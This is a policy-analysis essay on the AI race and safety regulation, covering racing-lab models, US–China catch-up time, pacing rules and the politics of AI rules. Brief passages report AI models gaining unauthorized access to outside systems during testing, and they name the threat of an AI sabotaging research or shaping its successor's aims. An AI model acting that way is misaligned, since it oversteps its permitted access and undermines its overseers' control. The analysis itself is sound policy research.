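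The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. This estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic learns about security in the meantime, which was the delay's stated purpose. The delay probably does Anthropic little harm, for the same reason that it achieves little. Even if Anthropic finished a full six weeks behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize in Gan's contest would fall only from 33 to 31 percent.

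### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the domestic race is a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord has four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

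1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

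Real incidents supported the concern about outside systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to third-party systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Its text leaves open that "laws or regulations" may make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the firms also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan.

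Gan applies the model to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab is still free to choose its research share and gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but the labs would offset part of the gain. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the racing labs would increase capability research to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 percent. Turning the accord's four layers into law would make them enforceable but still would not slow the race.

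That may understate the accord's value. Gan's model contains no auditors or board committees, so it can't show whether an auditor would catch a dangerous AI system in time, or whether a board that heard about one would stop it. It does show that the accord would have to work by catching dangerous systems, because the accord gives no firm a reason to go slower.

The accord may also go about as far as firms can by agreement. Gan cites lawyers who warn that even its regular meetings on safety standards could raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors on how fast to develop their products would raise much more serious ones, so a common rule on speed probably has to come from the government.

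### Which firms the rule binds, and how many there are

A binding rule can also make things worse if it applies to the wrong firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each invests in safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.

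The simplest version of their model shows how a weak rule backfires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revenue is four times the finished product's safety level, that the firms split it equally, and that each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The outcomes are then:

| Rule | Safety of finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
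| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 1 unit of safety. If the law requires the specialist to add 1.8, the developer can add nothing. The product then has 1.8 units of safety instead of 2, and the developer earns more. If the regulator sets a minimum for both firms, each can rely on the other's effort, and both earn more than they did without a rule. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule on the specialist alone lowers safety in a wide range of settings, although a strict enough one can raise it.

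This model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover racing or speed. But it implies that frontier firms have a reason to favour rules on the businesses that use their AI models over rules on themselves.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that as more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. Similarly, in Gan's model, two racing labs use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, three use 50 percent, and four or five use the maximum of 95 percent. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

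A government could therefore reduce the danger by having fewer frontier firms, although competition policy normally aims for the opposite. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability. Restricting computing power does not always help, because a firm in a small market may use some of its extra resources for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed, since it could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

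### Firms that the rule does not reach

All of these results leave out foreign firms. In Gan's model, having every lab publish its capability findings at once would slow domestic labs as much as a common rule would, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. But foreign labs could read the findings too.

A foreign lab adds danger that a domestic rule cannot remove. Suppose, as an extension of Gan's calculation, that one foreign lab races alongside the three at home and is as dangerous as each of them is at full speed. Without any rule, the probability of catastrophe is about 84 percent. A common rule at home lowers it to about 41 percent, compared with 6 percent in the original calculation. The rule would still roughly halve the risk, so it could be worthwhile even if the foreign lab ignored it.

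The harder problem is that the foreign lab could win the prize. Under a common rule, the home firms no longer compete with one another on speed, but the foreign lab is still racing and can now overtake all of them at once. The country is then in the same position as a single lab that slows down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei has acknowledged this limit, saying that a perceived need to stay ahead of China restricts how far democracies can slow their own firms. How much the country would lose by adopting a common rule depends on how far behind the foreign lab is when the rule takes effect.

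## Safety mandates as a competitive handicap

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States usually argue that a safety mandate would hand the lead to China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought that regulating before something bad happens would only slow everybody down. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," he said in an interview. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, which quotes him, replied in 2023 that the American lead was large enough to leave time for guardrails, even if they stifled some innovation. Most observers then thought Chinese firms were well behind. Estimates now put the gap at months, so the reply holds only if a mandate would delay American firms by less than their lead can absorb.

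That second delay is the catch-up time, the number of months the leader could halt before the follower draws level. It can be much longer than the lead.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model of domestic labs to two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower's own research adds a steady amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, the progress the follower gets from the leader's published, copied or stolen work, also closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month.

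When the leader halts, the follower's own research continues as before, but diffusion weakens as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the halt begins. The raw lead, G₀/(a + δG₀) months, is the time the follower would need to close the gap at its initial speed. The actual catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. If the follower copies nothing, u = 0 and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. At u = 3.9 the ratio is 2, and the same lead lasts twelve months.

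For a six-month lead, u = 3.9 means that diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. With the initial gap set at 100 units, the formula gives this course:

| Months since the halt | Gap left | Closed per month by diffusion | Closed per month by own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

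Gan's model assumes the twelve-month catch-up time and the six-month lead. Both come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Nobody has directly measured the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, or copying, but Gan's formula calculates the share those two judgments imply. With a twelve-month catch-up time, it is 94 percent if the lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six and 58 percent if it is eight. In Gan's fuller version, where growing compute and better AI models speed up the follower's research over time, the share is 81 percent at the start.

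The result depends heavily on the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, put here at 81 percent. That share implies that the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That seems low for a country with several competitive AI firms. If the follower kept its six-month lag and its initial speed but got only 61 percent of its progress from diffusion, it would catch up in 9.1 months, and at 41 percent in 7.6 months. A follower with no diffusion and as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months. So an official who believes that Chinese labs mostly copy American ones has more reason to think the United States can impose a mandate without losing its lead than an official who believes they mostly do their own research.

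### How large the American lead is

Recent estimates of the American lead disagree, partly because they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, that compares Chinese models anyone can download with the best American products. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but a benchmark percentage cannot be converted into months. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

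In the most recent estimate, by contrast, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The article attributes this risk to export controls, the state of China's own chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, catch-up time is twice the lead, so a four-month lead allows an eight-month halt and a nine-month lead allows an eighteen-month halt. If diffusion supplies only half, the same leads allow halts of about five and a half months and twelve and a half months. The eighteen-month figure is probably too high, because a crackdown on distillation that widened the lead to nine months would also reduce the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying, and with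 it the ratio of catch-up time to lead.

These figures also compare only released models, so they would not reflect a lead in models that American firms keep for internal use, or any unreleased Chinese model.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

A leader that a mandate slows but does not stop may keep its lead. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. If ν is at least a, the gap never closes, because copying can bring the follower close to the leader but not past it. If ν is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes the takeoff first.

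In Gan's calibrated model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. To match a follower running at 0.131 of the leader's full-speed pace, the leader needs 0.131², or 1.7 percent, of its full-speed research compute. A full-speed lab uses half of its compute for capability research, so the threshold is about 0.86 percent of the lab's total. A leader that only has to stay ahead until the end of its takeoff can go down to 0.85 percent, in which case it finishes at month 47, just as the follower catches up.

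With no foreign rival, the best common rule for three labs was a research share of 0.06 percent, which is far below this threshold. Under that rule, a leader with a racing follower loses its lead after about 13.6 months. A lab that spends 0.5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety loses its lead after about 20 months.

Rules above the threshold can delay the leader by more than the catch-up time and still preserve its lead, because the leader keeps making progress. By the same equations, a leader that spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research takes about 33 months to complete a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed. This 15-month delay is three months longer than the longest halt the model allows.

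The gap still narrows, and the remaining catch-up time shrinks with it. At a 2.5 percent research share, the leader's catch-up time falls to a low of 2.9 months, and at 0.85 percent it falls to about zero. A country in that position would fall behind if it stopped for half a year because one of its firms found that a new model was dangerous.

Gan looks for the constant research share that preserves the lead while minimizing the worldwide probability of catastrophe plus a small penalty for delay. With safety research held at its usual 5 percent, that share is 2.5 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. The follower's AI accounts for 33 of those 57 percentage points.

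### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project proposes four kinds of rule for pacing American firms, and would start with the simplest.

A pause would stop all improvement of frontier models, including those that firms use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring firms to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers (inference). The AI Futures Project treats this as a stopgap. Firms could stockpile training data in the meantime, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run the models they have.

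Compute floors would set minimum shares of a firm's compute for serving customers and for safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors with wide access inside the firms would check the split. Because a regulator could hardly tell safety research from capability research, firms would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A firm that used its safety share to make its models more capable would then also help its competitors.

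A third kind of rule would let firms use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The AI Futures Project recommends adopting either this lag or the compute floors, but not both.

The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each firm's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it, for example at 1 percent a month. That is far looser than the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project still considers a risk ceiling the best of the four options if regulators can carry it out well. It rewards whatever makes a firm safer, including slower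 but more transparent kinds of AI. But the estimates are subjective, so firms will press the assessors for lenient ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes.

Fear of falling behind also makes a risk ceiling hard to guarantee. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, represents the foreign rival as a deadline, under which each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. In this scenario, without safety research, the last model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits. Even if a firm devoted all its compute to safety research, reaching the ceiling would take about 17 of the 30 months available. A regulator can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody knows how productive it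 is.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests versions of all four rules against a follower that keeps racing. The table gives the percentage probability of catastrophe anywhere in the world. Its middle columns split this total by whose AI causes the catastrophe and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Rule in the leading country | Worldwide risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Worldwide risk if the follower always finishes |
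|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| 12-month pause, research compute to safety | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| Compute floors (5% capability, 25% safety) | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |

Without the follower, the risk ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, both rules are worse than no rule. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower catches up during those months, so there are two highly capable and dangerous programs instead of one. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

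The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view of timing. It wants most of the delay to come late, when more capable AIs can help with safety research, and it criticizes constant compute floors for mostly adding time at lower capability levels. It allows that extra time at lower levels may be better if firms protect their models poorly against theft and distillation. Gan's simulation fits this exception, because the follower gets four fifths of its initial progress from the leader.

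The first four columns of the table also make the very strong assumption that danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to neutralize the other program. The last column instead lets the follower's program finish too. The ceiling then does no worse than an unrestricted race, and the lag does slightly better, but every rule in the table leaves the risk above 85 percent. The finding that a domestic rule can raise worldwide risk thus depends on the assumption that the first completed takeoff ends the danger everywhere.

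### Slowing a follower that copies

A leader that slows down gives the follower less to copy. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit of a domestic mandate, since Chinese firms would have weaker American models to distill and weaker algorithms to steal. It adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would rather ask what the gap would look like if American firms slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return home, and the help that American models give to Chinese developers. They think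 distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

Gan's model contains the same effect. When the leader slows to the 0.85 percent floor, the follower doesn't reach the end of the takeoff until month 47, although the leader alone could have reached it by month 18. The extra months also let the follower accumulate safety knowledge. If each country's program runs to completion, this slowest rule (with 25 percent of compute on safety) gives a worldwide risk of 67 percent, against 99 percent for the race. The 67 percent is lower than any figure in the last column of the table.

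Slowing the leader only partly slows the follower, whose own research continues whatever the leader does and grows with its compute. A pause on training would also leave existing American models on sale, so Chinese firms could keep distilling them. Some safety rules even add to what the follower can copy. In a purely domestic scheme, the AI Futures Project would make publication mandatory only for safety research, partly because full transparency would reveal algorithms, though it notes that this matters less if Chinese firms would steal them anyway.

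Security requirements instead lengthen the leader's lead by slowing diffusion. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion, catch-up time in Gan's model would rise from 12 months to 14.9. The leader could then pause for about 15 months, and the worldwide probability of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, would raise catch-up time to 13.5 months. Gan does not estimate the cost of either measure, so these results do not show which is more cost-effective.

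Poor security also weakens the handicap argument. American firms are far from able to keep out a major state's intelligence service, according to the AI Futures Project. If they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. A slowdown that gave firms time to secure their models could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, a mandate with strict security rules could, on balance, help the country that adopts it.

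### What the rules now in force cost

No country has adopted anything like a 5 percent limit on capability research. Rules for frontier firms mostly require them to write, follow and publish safety plans, which costs little compared with developing a model.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated how much the European Union's AI Act would add to the cost of a general-purpose model. Compliance would cost 1.34 percent of the total investment for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, 0.22 percent for GPT-4 (roughly €1 million of about €457 million), and 0.07 percent for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The share falls with size because the main costs hardly grow: an extra team of five evaluators for about three to five months, an outside evaluation, and some €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

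The analysts used the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation, and assumed San Francisco salaries. But they had no technical standards to work from, and The Future Society used the result to argue for tougher rules than the negotiators were considering.

Gan's equations convert these costs into delays. If a lab took the whole cost out of its capability research and its compute fell in proportion to its spending, a cost of 0.22 percent would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by less than a day, and a cost of 1.34 percent would lengthen it by about five days. The evaluations could cause a longer delay if a firm had to finish them before release, but the firm could still use the model in its own research, so the delay would mainly affect sales.

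Compliance costs are a much heavier burden for small firms. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites older estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, or up to €400,000 for some types. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent said they had not. These results show a real burden, but it falls on firms that are not competing with China at the frontier.

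Official forecasts of compliance work may be too low. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. Two estimated that a California rule on risk assessments would take a firm 400 to 580 hours in its first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. Chatbot guesses are weak evidence, and even 580 hours would occupy one employee for only about 15 weeks, a negligible burden for a frontier firm.

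SB 53 of 2025, California's main frontier AI law, has no separately measured cost yet. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The law requires developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm, but outside audits are optional. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares SB 53 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required firms to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The stricter state bills failed, and those that became law mostly required what firms already did, though Illinois has since approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

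Legislatures have passed the cheap rules and dropped the expensive ones, so low costs under present law are little evidence of what a rule strict enough to slow a race would cost. They are still evidence against the claim that a disclosure law would hand the lead to China.

### When foreign competition favours strict rules

Even a rule with commercial costs may be worth more to a country that faces foreign competitors. A 2023 game-theoretic model of consumer AI addresses this question for legal practices that consumers would object to if they knew about them, such as covert use of personal data. The government chooses how strict to be, defined as how likely consumers are to find out. It aims to maximize their welfare, which depends on both protection and innovation.

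When foreign competition is strong, consumers get much of their benefit from foreign products. Innovation by domestic firms matters less to them and protection from misleading practices matters more, so strict rules are best. When foreign competition is weak, domestic firms can win a large market by improving their products, and they will do so even under strict rules. Only at intermediate levels of competition do strict rules threaten innovation enough that a government might do better to overlook occasional violations, but minimal regulation is never best for consumers.

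The model leaves out military and national security uses of AI and measures consumer welfare rather than state power, so it can't settle whether Washington should slow its frontier firms. It does undermine the assumption that more foreign competition always calls for looser rules.

### A test from anti-bribery law

The United States has deliberately handicapped its own firms before. In 1977, after hundreds of companies admitted to questionable payments abroad, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American firms to bribe foreign officials. No other major exporter had such a law, and some, including Germany, let firms deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. American executives complained that they were losing contracts to foreign competitors who could still pay bribes.

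Researchers disagreed about whether the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 hurt American business abroad. *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act: A New Perspective* (Graham 1984) found no sign that it had hurt American exports to countries where bribery was common. *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on US Exports* (Beck, Maher and Tschoegl 1991) found some evidence of losses in those markets. *Forbidden Payment* (Hines 1995) found larger effects, with American business activity in corrupt countries declining after 1977 on several measures, including direct investment and aircraft exports. The law's effect is hard to isolate because oil prices, exchange rates and foreign competition were changing in the same years.

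Complaints about lost business gave the US government a reason to spread its ban on foreign bribery abroad instead of repealing it. In 1988 Congress tried to remove the handicap by asking the president to seek matching rules from other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. The members adopted a convention against foreign bribery in 1997, and it took effect in 1999.

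The comparison offers some hope that other states would eventually follow an AI leader's safety mandates, but they might follow too late. The other exporters took twenty years to follow the United States, which could wait that long because an American firm that lost a contract one year could still win another the next. An AI leader whose rivals could catch up in about a year could not wait that long if losing the lead is permanent. The OECD members were also mostly allies of the United States.

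The argument continued in the United States even after other countries adopted similar anti-bribery rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, arguing that it made American companies less competitive. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines.

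## Who at home decides how strict the rules are

Congress responded to complaints about the anti-bribery law by seeking matching rules abroad, while Trump responded by pausing enforcement. Both accepted that the law handicapped American firms, so the policy also depended on who held power at home. A group with a veto may block an AI safety mandate that would barely set the country back in the race, and frightened voters may get one passed that would set it back a good deal. These groups determine what Putnam calls the country's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. In a race, what they will accept depends partly on what they think the rival is doing.

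### Washington's rules are still voluntary

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026) treated the order as a sharp change of course in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The process is voluntary and covers national security risks, as Williams (2026) explained in *Trump's new AI executive order*.

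Even a compulsory review would hardly affect the race. The review comes before public release, so a firm could keep using the new model in its own research and would lose at most a month of sales. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. The executive order that Trump signed the same day made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

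Binding rules on frontier firms have come from US states, where laws include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Trump administration and part of the industry want the federal government to override these rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China, as Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

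The White House has also pressured individual legislators. Early in 2026 it pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, to drop his AI transparency bill. He made AI companies' political money a campaign issue and won his primary for the state Senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Two members of Congress have proposed trading one side's demand for the other's. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the federal government would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for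 Three Years*, 2026).

A package like this can enlarge a win-set. Firms that dislike audits might accept them to escape many different state laws, and legislators who dislike the override might accept it to get the audits. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. One reason may be that the people who would lose state protections mostly aren't the ones asking for audits of frontier models. For example, a consumer who can no longer sue under a state law gains little from an inspection of OpenAI's training controls.

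### What the election money bought

Firms and their investors also tried to change who sits in Congress, and they funded opposing sides. Super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate races, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife have also given large sums. Anthropic is an important backer of the other network, Public First, which favours stronger safeguards.

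Over a quarter of the $79 million went into a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

Both networks had good records in the primaries. According to a count on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Leading the Future had won 25 of the 28 races in which it backed a candidate, with two still to come, and Public First had lost only the Bores race out of 11. A high win rate proves little when a network picks likely winners, and most of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Two committees linked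 to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

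The money may have influenced politicians in ways that election results do not show. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who pushes AI rules without the industry's input can expect Leading the Future to fund an opponent, and one who champions the rules can expect help from Public First. Nobody could count any legislators who quietly decided not to introduce a bill.

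Voters pushed towards restraint, though mainly over data centres. On election day they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Anger about the same issue also helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). These votes are weak evidence of support for limits on frontier models, because blocking a data centre protects a town's water and electricity bills but doesn't make any firm test a model. Separately, 64 percent of Americans told pollsters that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. If enough towns refuse data centres, they could still slow the race by limiting compute, though nobody would have chosen by how much.

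The new Congress meets in January 2027. In June, Kovacevich expected Democrats to take over and work on a bipartisan bill to regulate AI. Trump could veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. For ordinary legislation, the American win-set consists of the bills that a majority would pass and Trump would sign, plus those that two thirds would pass over his veto. The election made a majority for regulation more likely, but a two-thirds vote would still need many Republicans to break with Trump.

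### The foreign race as a domestic argument

Trump objects to regulation largely because he wants to keep the lead over China, and by 2 October he had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Others had used the argument before him. Vice President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. The next month OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

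Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, collected these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He thinks they share the premise that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. When a firm or an official points to the rival's progress, legislators who might otherwise have weighed a safety rule's costs and benefits start to treat opposing it as a patriotic duty. They can't easily check how fast the rival is moving or how much the rule would slow anyone, and the firms know more than they do, so the legislators weaken or delay the rule. People in the rival country can then cite that decision, and the rhetoric around it, against their own government's rules.

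The race model with a domestic term shows why claiming that a rival is racing is such an effective way to win a domestic fight over regulation. If a mandate helps a government at home only while the rival is restrained, a firm that dislikes the mandate can make it a political liability by convincing people that the rival is racing. The firm doesn't have to convince anyone that the mandate is bad policy, and its claim about the rival doesn't have to be true. The people best placed to make that claim have a commercial interest in it.

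The claim could still be true despite that interest, because Chinese firms are months behind and a strict enough rule could use up the American lead. Abiri replies that sacrificing regulation makes strategic sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects.

One assumption is that extra speed creates a durable lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A short lead means that a government gains little by giving up safety for speed, but also that a leader has little time to spend on safety. The reason the gap closed matters more, because a follower that only copies can't overtake a leader that keeps advancing.

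Another assumption is that rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri relies mostly on research about environmental law, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that regulation could encourage cleaner technology. This evidence supports rules such as disclosure and testing, whose measured costs are also small for frontier firms. It is much less relevant to a limit on the speed of AI development, because environmental standards made carmakers build cleaner cars but did not require them to stop designing new ones.

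The third assumption is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri's case against this one is the strongest, because many safeguards are themselves security measures. His examples are checks on where digital content comes from, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, evaluations of models' dangerous capabilities, and liability for developers. Without them, he argues, even modestly equipped groups could eventually get help with biological weapons. Requirements to protect models from theft would also slow the rival directly, by reducing diffusion. An official who cares only about beating China has reason to want rules like these. The case for a rule that only slows development depends on how likely that official thinks loss of control is.

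The competitiveness argument has also worked in the European Union, which is not close to the lead in AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It presented the delay as relief for European business. The proposed delay did not apply to the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI.

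### What bank regulators did for their largest banks

Legislators are open to the argument because they depend on firms for information, but specialist regulators might be harder to sway. The best evidence comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks, adopts new rules only by unanimous agreement and expects its members to put global stability ahead of purely national interests. It keeps its negotiations secret, but individual regulators' positions were leaked to the trade journal Risk.net.

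Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, worked out how regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan voted on the issues in two rounds of talks, Basel II and Basel III. They used the leak, speeches, testimony and other records, and compared the votes with banks' published comments on the same proposals.

A regulator was 30 percent more likely to oppose a proposal if its national champions, the country's largest banks, opposed it. The estimate controls for country and issue, which accounts for regulators who object to everything and proposals that were unpopular everywhere. Regulators' opposition was 45 percent stronger when the home banks objected and foreign banks were neutral, which suggests that regulators cared about competitive disadvantage in particular. Objections from smaller banks had no effect, even where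 those banks together held more of the domestic market. Regulators who had once worked for large banks were the most likely to side with them.

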